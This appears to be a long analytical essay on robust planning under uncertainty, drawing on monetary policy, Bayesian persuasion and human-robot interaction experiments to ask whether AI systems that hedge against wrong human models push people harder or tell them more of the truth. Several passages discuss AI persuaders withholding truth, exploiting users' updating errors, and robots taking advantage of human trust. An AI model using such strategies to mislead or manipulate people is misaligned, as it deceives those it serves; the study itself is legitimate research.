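Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, in *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, came to the subject with a puzzle. The Federal Reserve appeared to react much less strongly than the best rules in economists' models, and they wondered whether doubt about those models could explain it. In their model, people's expectations of the future affect the economy today. When they placed no structure on the possible errors, the robust rules mostly reacted more strongly. For a central bank that cares mainly about inflation, the long-run response of the interest rate to a point of inflation rose from 16.7 to between 21 and 23. (For one that cares more about output, one of the two robust rules responded less to output than the ordinary rule did.)

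When they confined the errors to particular parts of the model, the rules were much milder. The response to inflation ranged from 1.1 to 3.2, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary best rule and 2.6 for the rule they estimated from the Federal Reserve's behaviour. But they had also changed the goal, choosing these rules to keep the economy stable under the widest possible range of errors, whether or not it performed well. Caution produced restraint here, but if the baseline model was right, the expected loss under the mild rules was between 4.8 and 17.3, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary rule. The result also doesn't show that the Federal Reserve was planning robustly.

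Barlevy traces the strong reactions in the early studies to features of their models other than the worst-case rule, and isolates two of them. In Brainard's own problem, the worst-case rule can restrain the planner at least as much as averaging can, since it can lead the planner to do nothing.

One is doubt about how long a disturbance lasts. Suppose frightening news stories knock patients' confidence in the tablets, and part of each week's loss carries over to the next. The app sees last week's loss and sends enough reassurance to offset the part it expects to remain. If 60% remains, it offsets 60%. Now suppose the share could be anything from 30% to 90%. If ρ is the true share and s the share the app offsets, the part of the loss that depends on s is proportional to

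(ρ − s)² / (1 − ρ²)

The denominator is there because lasting disturbances pile up, which increases the loss from a given percentage error. The worst-case app offsets 71%, which makes the losses at 30% and 90% equal. An averaging app with symmetric beliefs about ρ would also offset more than 60%, so the extra effort isn't specific to worst-case planning.

The other feature is doubt about the trade-off between two goals. Suppose the app penalises the square of the remaining gap and the square of the time it takes up. It chooses what share of the gap to close and continues until it has done so. If it plans as though its model is correct, it closes half of the gap. If a minute might move the patient only 5 points instead of 10, closing any given share could take twice as long, and an app that plans for the worst case closes only a fifth. In the economic version, the central bank lets inflation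 drift further from its target to keep output steadier. Economists called such policies aggressive because they looked at output, the goal the bank was protecting, but someone who looked at inflation would have called them timid.

### Steering expectations that the planner cannot predict

Most of these studies concern doubt about how the economy works. In 2010 the economist Michael Woodford considered a central bank that trusts its model of the economy but isn't sure what the public will believe. That bank's situation is much closer to that of an AI system that distrusts its human model, because the bank works largely by influencing expectations. Firms that expect high inflation raise their prices now, so the bank has to accept more inflation or less output.

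In Woodford's model, a central bank announces in advance how inflation will respond to future shocks, such as a jump in production costs. Standard theory assumes the public expects exactly what the announcement implies. Woodford assumes only that the public's beliefs are not too far from this. People agree with the bank about which events are impossible but may assign different probabilities to the rest. The bank applies multiplier preferences to these beliefs, with its own beliefs as the baseline. The worst case is the set of public beliefs that would most damage the bank's objective. In related work by Hansen and Sargent, the public is itself cautious and fears whatever would be worst for the public.

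The main result is a bound on how strongly inflation may respond to shocks. Let p be the amount by which the announced policy lets next period's inflation rise after a typical (one standard deviation) shock. The bank thinks the next shock will be zero on average, but the public may expect it to be μ standard deviations above or below zero. The relative entropy is μ²/2, so the penalty is θμ²/2. The public's forecast of inflation is then off by pμ. This error feeds into current output, and because the bank's loss depends on the square of the miss, for large μ the loss grows by about

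(λδ²p² / 2κ²) μ²

where λ is the weight the bank puts on output, κ is how strongly output affects inflation and δ is the weight on the next period relative to the present one. The penalty keeps the worst case finite only if it grows faster than this, which requires

p² < θκ² / (δ²λ)

The same kind of limit kept the multiplier app's effort below 0.77. A bank that trusts the public's expectations lets inflation respond in proportion to the size of the shocks, while a cautious bank keeps the response below the bound however large the shocks are. The public has more room to misjudge inflation when it varies more with events, so the cautious bank makes it easier to predict.

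A cautious central bank lets inflation, which people have to forecast, respond less to a jump in costs. This isn't quite the same as doing less, because holding inflation down can mean accepting a deeper fall in output. In one respect, the cautious bank also goes further than one that trusts people to believe its promises. After a jump in costs, the best ordinary policy is to promise lower inflation later, until prices are back where they would have been. The promise helps immediately because it lowers the inflation that firms expect. A bank that can't count on people to believe all of this promises a larger reduction and keeps at it longer. In Woodford's numerical example, it eventually pushes prices below their original path by about twice the initial rise. Caution therefore makes policy depend more on past events, even though inflation's immediate response is weaker.

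It also matters whether the bank can commit to future policy. Without commitment, it chooses inflation in each period and takes what people already expect as given. Caution then makes inflation respond more strongly to shocks, the opposite of what happens with commitment. The bank fears that people will expect higher inflation after a jump in costs, which would make inflation harder to hold down, so it lets inflation rise further. Average inflation also rises. When the shocks or the bank's doubts are large enough, the model has no stable outcome of this kind. The same preferences, with the same θ, can therefore produce a milder or a stronger response depending on whether the planner can commit.

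The blood-pressure app might commit to a published schedule of responses to missed doses. By analogy with Woodford's bank, a cautious app with such a schedule would react less sharply to a single missed dose and follow up for longer. If the app instead decided each day what to send, without regard to what patients had come to expect, caution might make it react more sharply to each missed dose.

Woodford also objects to a central bank adopting a specific model of how people learn and choosing the policy that works best in it. Such a policy might appear to do better than anything possible with correct expectations, because it leads people into systematic errors that happen to help the bank. Woodford doubts that a bank should act on this, since it would be relying on people to keep making the mistakes its policy exploits. The objection is more about prediction than morals, and it applies even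 if the model fits past data well. The robots that people learned to disregard in Sagheb and colleagues' study ran into this problem. A hedging planner that distrusts its model of people's mistakes at least has less reason to build a plan on them, though whether it also tells people more of the truth is a separate question.

### When people see the caution coming

Brainard's policymaker takes the gap as given, but Dupraz and colleagues study a case where the gap depends partly on people's expectations. Their central bank cares only about inflation and is unsure how strongly interest rates affect it, so it follows Brainard's formula and does less than it would if it were certain. People know this, so they expect inflation to miss the target, and their expectations move inflation further from it.

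Suppose a shock would leave inflation one point below target, and the bank's doubts are large enough for Brainard's formula to cut its effort to 0.57 of what would close the gap (the figure for an averaging planner in the backfire example). If the shock takes everyone by surprise, the bank pushes by 0.57 and inflation ends up 0.43 below target, as it intended. If people saw the shock coming, they also foresaw the shortfall of 0.43. Lower expectations widen the gap to 1.43, so the bank pushes by 0.82 and leaves a shortfall of 0.61. People foresee that as well. The process settles when the gap G satisfies

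G = 1 + 0.43G

which gives 1.75. The bank then pushes by 0.57 × 1.75 = 1.00, exactly as hard as a bank with no doubts, and inflation still ends up 0.75 below target. It has taken all of the risk that it meant to avoid and has a worse result to show for it.

Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. A bank that could commit itself would avoid it by responding fully to shocks that people foresee and holding back only on surprises. If it can't commit, they suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. In another version of their model, people revise their expectations slowly, so the cautious policy works at first, but the bank has to push harder later as expectations adjust. A short trial of a cautious AI system could miss the problem for the same reason.

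The full effect occurs only if expectations affect the outcome one for one. If they counted for only half as much, the bank would push by 0.73 and miss by 0.55, so its caution would still reduce its effort somewhat. With many AI systems, people's expectations probably count for closer to half as much, or even less. For example, a patient's belief about the tablets doesn't depend much on how hard the patient expects the app to argue.

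In traffic, however, drivers who know that an autonomous car holds back when it is unsure of them have a reason to take advantage of it, as they did of the transparent car in Mun and colleagues' experiment. The car then has to push harder or wait longer. Other drivers could easily anticipate this caution if a published law required it. The same effect could arise in negotiation, where people will bargain harder with a system they expect to settle for less.

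### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with a central bank is most useful where people's expectations of the planner affect what happens. Some planners also know the mechanics of their task fairly well but not the minds they work on. For example, a robot's designers may understand its motors almost perfectly and still have only a rough idea of what the person beside it will think. Woodford's method hedges only against errors in the part of the model that describes what people think. Similarly, *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* would let a statistician hedge only against errors in the facts they trust less.

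But a central bank makes one policy for everybody, in public, and journalists and traders study its long record of decisions. An AI system can send each person a different message in private, so people have little chance to compare messages and work out its policy. Somebody who talks to a sales chatbot once has no history with it. Woodford assumes that people roughly understand the planner's policy, as do Dupraz and colleagues in a different form, but this assumption is much less plausible for such systems. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users noticed only slightly more bias in a chatbot that was secretly arguing with them. An AI system may be able to exploit the same mistake for longer than a central bank could, which weakens Woodford's practical objection to doing so.

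The baseline is also different for an AI planner. Woodford's bank starts from what people would believe if they understood its policy correctly and allows for errors around that. An AI planner usually starts from a fitted model or a simulated user, which may be wrong about the average person. For a chatbot with no written-down model, it isn't clear what would count as effort. Writing less might be a form of restraint, but a chatbot could also write less because it has found a more effective argument.

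The largest difference is probably in the goals. Economists usually assume that a central bank dislikes inflation below its target as much as inflation above it, and Brainard's restraint depends on this kind of penalty for missing in either direction. A tutor who wants a pupil to hold an accurate belief has a similar goal. A system that earns money when somebody buys, signs up or donates is much closer to the app with the threshold, because it loses little by pushing too far. If its model set includes people on whom pushing backfires, worst-case planning may stop it from pushing at all, but if its designers consider only people who respond weakly, the same method makes it push every customer as hard as the most reluctant one requires.

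## Does a hedging persuader tell people more of the truth?

Besides deciding how hard to push, the blood-pressure app decides what to reveal, and doubt about the patient might change that too. Economists study this choice with a model called Bayesian persuasion. The planner, called the sender, commits in advance to a rule for what the other person, the receiver, will learn in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs after seeing the message, and then acts in their own interest.

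The sender in this model can withhold or blur the truth but can't lie. For example, a prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the results. So honesty here means how much of the truth the receiver learns. The model doesn't cover a chatbot that invents facts, or one whose users have no idea how it chooses what to tell them.

### Leaving the judge barely convinced

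The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor and a judge both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation and convicts 30 defendants if the investigation reveals everything. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant reported as guilty is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but has no better option after any single report.

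Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs after the various reports average out to the starting 30%. Here the judge ends at 50% in 60 of 100 cases and at zero in the other 40. If the "guilty" report made the judge surer than a conviction requires, the prosecutor could extend it to a few more innocent people and still win. The prosecutor's best rule therefore leaves the judge just sure enough to convict.

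That makes it fragile, because if the judge's starting belief is actually 29%, the same report raises that belief to only 48.8% and the judge acquits everyone. Yang and Zhang (2024) give a similar example in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*. A third of a seller's apples are good, and by describing just under half of the bad ones as "probably good", the seller makes a sale about two thirds of the time. But the buyer will never buy if they think only 32% of the apples are good, or if a good apple is worth 0.98 to them instead of the 1 the seller assumed.

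### Guarding against a more sceptical judge

The obvious remedy is to leave a margin. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies a sender who doesn't know the receiver's starting belief and plans for the worst one possible. When there are only two states of the world, such as guilt and innocence, the worst case is always the judge who starts out most doubtful of guilt. The robust rule is then the ordinary rule for that judge. If the prosecutor is right that 30% are guilty, guarding against more sceptical judges has these effects:

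| Lowest starting belief the prosecutor guards against | Innocent defendants reported as "guilty" | Convictions per 100 defendants | Wrongful convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no hedging) | 43% | 60 | 30 |
| 28% | 39% | 57 | 27 |
| 20% | 25% | 48 | 18 |
| 10% | 11% | 38 | 8 |

More doubt about the judge makes this prosecutor more honest, up to a point, and a small margin for error loses the prosecutor little. But if the judge might be certain that everyone is innocent, no rule can persuade the judge in the worst case, so the worst-case criterion gives the prosecutor no reason to prefer one rule to another.

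With more than two states, doubt can also change who bears the cost of the deception. Suppose defendants score 0 (clearly innocent), 1 (borderline) or 2 (clearly guilty), and the judge convicts if the expected score is at least 1.6. In Kosterina's example, the prosecutor thinks the judge either gives scores of 1 and 2 a 50% chance each or gives 0 and 2 a 50% chance each. The best single recommendation that both judges would follow covers every defendant who scores 2, two thirds of those who score 1, and a quarter of those who score 0. These fractions follow Kosterina's general formula. For a score ω below the judge's threshold w*, the prosecutor recommends conviction with probability

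min{ c / (w* − ω), 1 }

or else with probability zero, if the score isn't worth including. Here c is 0.4.

If the prosecutor instead knew that the judge's starting belief was halfway between the two (25%, 25% and 50%), and held the same belief, the best rule would recommend conviction for every borderline defendant and an eighth of the clearly innocent. The prosecutor's uncertainty therefore leads to a third fewer convictions of borderline defendants but twice as many of clearly innocent ones. If each wrongful conviction counts in proportion to how far the score falls short of 1.6, the two rules do the same harm.

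In Kosterina's full model, which allows a wider range of starting beliefs, the receiver always does better with an ignorant sender than with one who knows the receiver's belief exactly. But making an ignorant sender more ignorant can leave both worse off.

### When the judge may hear from somebody else

Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, consider a prosecutor who knows exactly what the judge believes but not what else the judge will hear. The prosecutor doesn't know whether a witness will appear, how much the witness knows or which side they favour.

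In their example, half of the defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanour and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least two thirds, and the prosecutor wants the longest possible sentences. A convicted defendant gets the maximum sentence if a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. Otherwise the sentence falls in proportion as a felony becomes less likely, reaching the minimum when the crime is certain to be a misdemeanour. Suppose the minimum is 2 years, the maximum is 10, and there are 400 defendants.

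An ordinary prosecutor reports "guilty" for all 200 guilty defendants and for 100 of the 200 innocent ones. Exactly two thirds of those 300 defendants are guilty, with felonies as common as misdemeanours, and all 300 go to prison for 10 years, including the 100 who are innocent.

A hostile witness can defeat this plan by telling the truth about a single case. If the witness proves that one of the 300 defendants committed a felony, that leaves 199 guilty among the other 299. This is 66.6%, just short of two thirds, so the judge acquits all 299. The plan therefore guarantees the prosecutor almost no convictions.

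Revealing everything guarantees an average of 3 years per defendant, because no witness has anything to add. No rule can guarantee more, since a witness could always reveal everything. But Dworczak and Pavan point out that the prosecutor can get the same guarantee while revealing less. Under their robust rule, the prosecutor identifies the innocent and reports the other 200 as "guilty" without saying of what. The worst a hostile witness can do is reveal who did what, which brings the average down to 3 years. If no witness appears, all 200 get the maximum.

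| Rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Sentence for a misdemeanour if no witness appears | Average sentence if no witness appears | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Half | 10 years | 7.5 years | About 0 |
| Full disclosure | None | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Robust | None | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |

Hedging fully protects the innocent, but lesser offenders still serve 10 years instead of the 2 they would serve if the truth were known.

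The prosecutor here first discards every rule that doesn't have the best guarantee, then picks the remaining rule that does best if no witness appears. The worst case need not take absolute priority, though. A prosecutor who weighs the two columns on the right would choose the robust rule over the ordinary one once the guarantee gets more than about 45% of the weight.

Dworczak and Pavan's separation theorem gives the general pattern. Let V(μ) be the sender's payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and settles any tie against the sender. A set of states is admissible if every belief μ confined to that set satisfies

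V(μ) ≥ Σ μ(ω) V(certainty that ω is true)

The right-hand side is the sender's average payoff from revealing the truth. A rule is robust exactly when it does best under the sender's own expectations, among rules whose every message leaves the receiver unsure only between states in an admissible set. Misdemeanour and felony form an admissible set, because vagueness about them never shortens the average sentence. Innocence and guilt don't form one, because if the judge thinks guilt is possible but unlikely, everyone goes free, and the prosecutor would have done better to reveal the truth. One such belief is enough to rule out any message that leaves the judge even slightly unsure between innocence and guilt, because an outsider could then steer the judge to that belief.

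This sender tells the truth where somebody could use its vagueness against it, and stays vague elsewhere. The seller in Dworczak and Pavan's model does the same. The buyer values each item at a fixed amount more than the seller does. The robust seller reveals just enough for the buyer to distinguish any two qualities that differ by more than this amount. If the buyer couldn't tell them apart, the buyer's suspicion could block the sale of the better item.

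With only two states, either full disclosure is the only robust rule or hedging changes nothing. Full disclosure is the only robust rule for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, so doubt about witnesses would eliminate all 30 wrongful convictions. In *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Hu and Weng (2018) had already found that full disclosure is optimal for a sender that plans for the worst case and knows nothing about the receiver's private information. They also found that a sender that is only slightly unsure can do almost as well as it could with no doubt, although it generally has to adjust its rule. Slight doubt therefore need not make the sender much more honest.

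Dworczak and Pavan prove that for any ordinary solution, there is a robust solution that is either more informative or not comparable with it. They use Blackwell's standard, under which one rule is more informative than another if adding random noise to its messages could reproduce the other's. A robust solution that reveals more about one thing and less about another counts as not comparable, so the result doesn't show that robustness means more disclosure. Even this result can fail if the outside information doesn't depend on which message the sender happened to send.

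It also matters whether receivers talk to each other. Suppose two judges must both agree to convict, and the defendant gets the shorter of the two sentences they propose. If the judges might question different witnesses and keep the answers to themselves, hiding whether a crime is a misdemeanour or a felony becomes risky for the prosecutor. One judge might learn the truth while the other gets a clue that is right two thirds of the time. With equal numbers of misdemeanours and felonies, the average sentence would then be 5.6 years, compared with 6 if the prosecutor had revealed everything. Full disclosure is the only robust rule in this case. Somewhat surprisingly, the prosecutor goes back to hiding the difference if it knows that the judges share everything they learn.

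### Knowing only how often judges convict

A persuader may fully control what the receiver hears and still lack basic facts that the receiver knows. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a new prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. The experienced judge does know. As in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely.

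A 40% conviction rate is consistent with anywhere from 20% to 70% of defendants being guilty. If earlier prosecutors were as zealous as possible, half of the people convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so 20% of defendants were guilty. If earlier prosecutors wanted acquittals, everyone convicted was guilty and so were half of those acquitted, so 70% of defendants were guilty. The robust rule is the one a prosecutor would ordinarily use if 20% were guilty. The prosecutor recommends convicting all of the guilty and a quarter of the innocent, which guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40%.

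The number of wrongful convictions this causes depends on the true share of guilty defendants. The table compares this prosecutor with one who knows the share.

| True share guilty | Convictions per 100, unsure prosecutor | Wrongful convictions, unsure prosecutor | Convictions per 100, informed prosecutor | Wrongful convictions, informed prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
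| 30% | 47.5 | 17.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 12.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 70% | 77.5 | 7.5 | 100 | 30 |

When the chance of guilt is 20%, the two prosecutors behave identically, and half of all convictions are wrongful. At 70%, the informed prosecutor discloses nothing, because the judge already thinks guilt likely enough to convict everyone. The unsure prosecutor can't rely on that, so it clears three quarters of the innocent defendants, and wrongful convictions fall from 30 to 7.5 per 100 defendants. Its doubt leads it to disclose more, but not everything, because there is no witness whose testimony it has to guard against.

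The protection might not last, either. Suppose 70% of defendants are guilty and each new prosecutor knows only the latest conviction rate. The first prosecutor's caution produces a rate of 77.5%. The next infers that at least 38.75% of defendants are guilty and recommends convicting 63% of the innocent. That raises the rate to 89%, so the third recommends convicting 80% of the innocent. Each higher rate leads the next prosecutor to recommend convicting more of the innocent, so wrongful convictions rise from 7.5 per 100 defendants to 19, then 24, and approach the informed prosecutor's 30.

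Rosenthal's result requires that there be only two states. With three or more, no rule is guaranteed to match the past conviction rate (unless that rate is zero or 100%), because a rule that works for one possible mix of defendants can fail for another. The sender then has a strong reason to learn more about the facts before it speaks.

### People who update or choose imperfectly

All of these judges apply Bayes' rule perfectly, which real people don't. Suppose a judge who starts out 30% sure of guilt follows the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiment. Kamenica and Gentzkow's "guilty" report would then raise the judge's belief to about 48% instead of the 50% needed to convict, and the prosecutor would lose every case. A prosecutor who knew the curve would report 39% of the innocent as guilty instead of 43% and win 57 cases in 100.

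de Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that this kind of adjustment is possible for many kinds of error. In the standard method, one plots the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and stretches the lowest possible concave curve over the top. The height of that curve at the starting belief is the most the sender can get. Their result extends the method to a large class of mistaken updating rules. According to *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), theorists now work mainly with a class they call "systematic distortions". A sender who knows a person's errors can therefore plan around them much as it plans around Bayes' rule, and it has no need to hedge.

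Whether a known error leads to more honesty depends on its direction. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, model people who lean toward beliefs they enjoy but pay a psychological price for self-deception, which is proportional to relative entropy. If μ is the correct belief and u the payoff the person looks forward to, the belief they adopt is proportional to

μ e^(ρu)

where ρ measures how wishful they are. This is the mirror image of the worst-case model in multiplier preferences, since it gives extra weight to good outcomes.

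Suppose going without the tablets is worth 10 to a healthy patient and 0 to one who is at risk, while taking them is worth 6 to either. A Bayesian patient takes them once the risk reaches 40%. With ρ at 0.1, a wishful patient takes them only once the risk reaches 52%. If 30% of patients are at risk and the app wants everyone to take the tablets, it can send healthy patients the same warning as at-risk ones and still persuade them, but only up to a limit, which is 64% of healthy patients if they are Bayesian and 39% if they are wishful. Wishful thinking therefore makes these patients harder to fool. It makes clients easier to fool when a broker sells a risky investment, because they already want to believe in the payoff and the broker can make the sale while telling them less of the truth.

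When the sender doesn't know the size of the error, a receiver with two options is again like the judge with an unknown starting belief, so the sender leaves a margin. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can gain even from a judge who dreads wrongful convictions, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that dread. Yang and Zhang allow for receivers who might choose any option that is nearly as good as their best one. If the apple buyer might refuse a purchase with an expected gain of up to 0.1, the seller has to convince the buyer that the apple is at least 55% likely to be good. The seller can then pass off 41% of the bad apples instead of nearly 50%. Yang and Zhang also find that simply recommending an option is no longer always the sender's best strategy. With two options and three states, sending only recommendations can halve the sender's payoff.

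Uncertainty about how a receiver updates beliefs can also make a sender say less. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) assumes only that the receiver's estimate lies within some distance ε of the correct one. In a simple version of the problem, x is how far a patient's benefit from the tablets is above or below average, and the app's goal is for the patient to believe this difference is 1.5x. The app's loss is the squared distance between the patient's belief and 1.5x.

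With a perfect Bayesian, the app tells the whole truth, because the truth leaves the patient 0.5x from the app's target and silence leaves them 1.5x away. Now suppose the patient's estimate could be off by as much as ε. After the truth, the worst error pushes the patient further from the target, so the loss is

(0.5|x| + ε)² = 0.25x² + ε|x| + ε²

If the app says nothing, the patient can't tell whether x is positive or negative. The same error then helps with some patients and hurts with others, so the average loss is 2.25x² + ε². Telling the truth is better only if |x| is more than ε/2, so the app informs patients whose benefit is unusually large or small and says nothing to the rest. If the app wants the patient's estimate to be k times the truth (with k above one half), the cutoff for |x| is 2ε|1 − k| / (2k − 1).

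At k = 1, where the app's only goal is for the patient to be right, the cutoff is zero and no amount of doubt makes it withhold anything. Otherwise, it withholds more as ε grows. Massicot and Langbort find that the sender in their general problem also tends to share less as the receiver departs further from Bayes' rule, which leaves the receiver worse off. I expect this case to be common in practice, since it needs only a persuader whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's and a listener who might misunderstand.

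### Doubt about what people want, and whether silence is safe

A sender may also be unsure of the receiver's preferences. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove that for almost every combination of payoffs, a very small uncertainty of this kind reduces the sender's payoff very little. The exceptions are cases where the sender's plan already depended on an indifferent receiver choosing the action the sender prefers.

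In one of their exceptions, hedging works against honesty. A job candidate, equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, chooses which referees the recruiter hears from. The recruiter can reject the candidate, offer a short contract (worth 0.1 to the candidate) or offer a long one (worth 1). A recruiter who is certain the candidate is qualified is almost indifferent between the two contracts. If the recruiter would then choose the long one, the candidate's best plan is to reveal everything, which is worth 0.5 on average.

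A candidate who plans for the worst case fears that the recruiter will never offer the long contract, and so aims for the short one. The recruiter needs to be only 75% sure to offer that, which lets a third of unqualified candidates pass as qualified. This plan guarantees 0.067, compared with 0.05 for telling the full truth. To gain 0.017 in the bad case, the candidate gives up more than 0.4 in the good one and also deceives the recruiter. Minimax regret rules out this plan, because its largest regret is at least 0.4, while that of full disclosure is below 0.1. Two standard ways of hedging against the same doubt therefore lead to different choices about whether to mislead.

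Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, give axioms for a sender who fears that more information will leak than it intended. The sender values a rule σ by its worst result over a set L(σ) of rules at least as informative as σ, and expects the receiver to break ties against the sender. Their most distinctive axiom requires that the sender's fear of leaks not depend on which options the receiver has.

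They also assume that silence is safe for the sender, because the receiver then has no message to check. This assumption can reverse the result in the witness example. Suppose 70% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. If a witness might appear whatever the prosecutor does, the robust choice is full disclosure, and the innocent go free. But if an inquiry can start only when the prosecutor speaks, the robust choice is silence, and the judge convicts everyone. Similarly, an app that never mentions a side effect might give patients no reason to look it up.

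### The doubt that matters for an AI system

Of these doubts, only the fear of outside information can make a self-interested sender reveal everything, but only on points where exposure would harm the sender. Doubt about how easily the receiver is convinced usually leads the sender to leave a margin, which reduces deception without ending it. Doubt about how accurately people update, or about what they want, can make the sender less informative than it would be if it were sure.

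That is awkward for a rule about human models, because a developer could guard against every error in its model of how users update their beliefs and still assume that the user hears from nobody else. The system's planning would then ignore the risk that another source might contradict it. That assumption may often be nearly true in private conversations, particularly on subjects where users can't easily check what they hear or don't think to.

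The theory also gives the receiver more protection than most conversations with a chatbot do. Its judges know the prosecutor's rule and discount what they hear, which is why the prosecutor has to include so much truth. Users who don't know a system's rule can't do this, and a system that can make false statements doesn't need to include the truth at all. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants seemed to respond more to the number of claims than to their accuracy. With such listeners, even a system designed to guard heavily against failing to persuade could add more claims, whether or not they are true.

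## What happened when machines that influence people were made robust, or were given wrong models?

In theory, hedging can make a planner push people harder or less hard, and make it more or less honest. Only a few experiments bear on which happens in practice. The most relevant one uses a robot arm that hedges against a wrong human model while it influences what a person does. In other experiments, researchers gave a wrong human model to planners that don't hedge and measured how much worse the planners performed.

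### A robot arm that reaches first

In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) simulated a robot arm and a human arm sharing a table with two mugs and two bottles. Each has a target object, and neither knows the other's. The simulated human avoids taking the same kind of object as the robot. It estimates where the robot's arm is heading and switches from a bottle to a mug if the robot seems to be heading for a bottle. The robot can therefore clear its own path by reaching first, but the arms may collide if the human doesn't switch in time.

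Their method, called SLIDE, treats the task as a game against an imaginary opponent who controls the human arm. Let g be positive when the arms collide, and let l be zero or less once the robot has reached an object. The value of a state x is

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over the robot's moves of max over the human's moves of V(next state) } }

If V is zero or less, the robot can reach an object without a collision, whatever the opponent does.

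An opponent that could move the human arm in any way would make the robot very cautious. SLIDE therefore restricts the opponent with a neural network trained on simulated reaching. Given the robot's plan for the next two seconds, the network predicts several ways the human might move during the next second, with a probability for each. SLIDE discards the least likely movements and lets the opponent do anything within the range spanned by the rest. This range is the model set, and it depends on the robot's plan. If the robot plans to take a bottle, the network predicts that the human will reach for a mug, so the opponent has little room to get in the way. On average, the opponent could use about 40% of the possible range of force at each joint.

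Pandya and colleagues compared SLIDE with four other controllers, running 1,000 trials with each.

| Controller | What it assumes about the human | Collisions | Reached an object within 15 seconds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | Nothing | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety rule | Overrides movements that look risky | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Full worst case | Could move in any way | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
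| Worst case over likely movements | Ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | Responds to the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

All three worst-case controllers reduced collisions from 28.5% to below 2%. Hedging may not explain all of the reduction, because these controllers also learned in training how to reach the objects, while the controller with no safety layer used a simpler method. The difference between 1.4% and 1.9% is only five collisions in 1,000 trials and could easily be chance, but the drop from 2.6 to 1.9 seconds is too large to be chance. In theory, the full worst-case controller should never collide from a safe starting position. It probably collided because the researchers could solve the game only approximately.

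SLIDE saved time by influencing the human. In one trial, the full worst-case controller held the arm back from every object until the human had moved away, while SLIDE reached straight for a bottle and the human switched to a mug. A robot that plans for a human who might do anything can't count on that human giving way. SLIDE can, because it plans against a narrower set of human models. Pandya and colleagues intended this influence, since they want robots to be "maximally influential, but only when a safety backup control exists". Planning robustly in this way protects the person from a collision, but it doesn't limit how often the robot gets the object that both of them wanted.

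### When people don't respond as predicted

The researchers then changed the simulated human without retraining the robot. One new human never changed its choice of object, and SLIDE did about as well with it as before, colliding in 1.8% of trials and taking 2.0 seconds. In one trial, the robot tried for a few steps to steer this human toward another bottle, then stopped and chose a different object itself. The other new human always went for whatever it thought the robot wanted, and collisions doubled to 3.8%.

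Pandya and colleagues think SLIDE coped with the stubborn human because that human's movements stayed within the range the opponent was allowed. The contrary human sometimes moved outside it. They tested only SLIDE on these two humans, so it isn't clear how much safer the full worst-case controller would have been. They suggest switching to that controller when predictions start to fail. The test was also fairly mild, since the researchers wrote the rules for all three humans and none of the humans changed tactics over time.

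A cautious robot may also fail to learn how it affects people. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya and Liu (2022) simulated a person who walks toward a goal and steers away from a robot. The robot starts with a wrong estimate of how strongly the person reacts to it, and corrects it from observation. One version of the robot sought out situations it couldn't predict, another avoided them, and a third just went about its task.

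The version that avoided uncertainty soon predicted the person's movements well, because it stayed so far away that it hardly affected them. But its model was the worst of the three in tests on ordinary encounters. The version that sought uncertainty learned the best model, though a separate safety system stepped in about 20 times per run, compared with less than once for the version that avoided uncertainty. With a robot that affected people from further away, the safety system no longer interfered with learning. Like the version that avoided uncertainty, the blood-pressure app limited what it could learn, because it stopped sending campaigns and so never learned whether they worked.

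A robot can also be wrong about whether people realize it is misleading them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot and person laying a table in two rounds. Each scores a point for every plate on the table, minus a penalty that rises with the square of the number they carry at once. The robot's penalty is small, but the person doesn't know this. If the robot brings two plates in each round, it scores 2.4 and the person scores 4. If it brings one plate and stops, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two more. The robot then scores 2.8 and the person scores 2.

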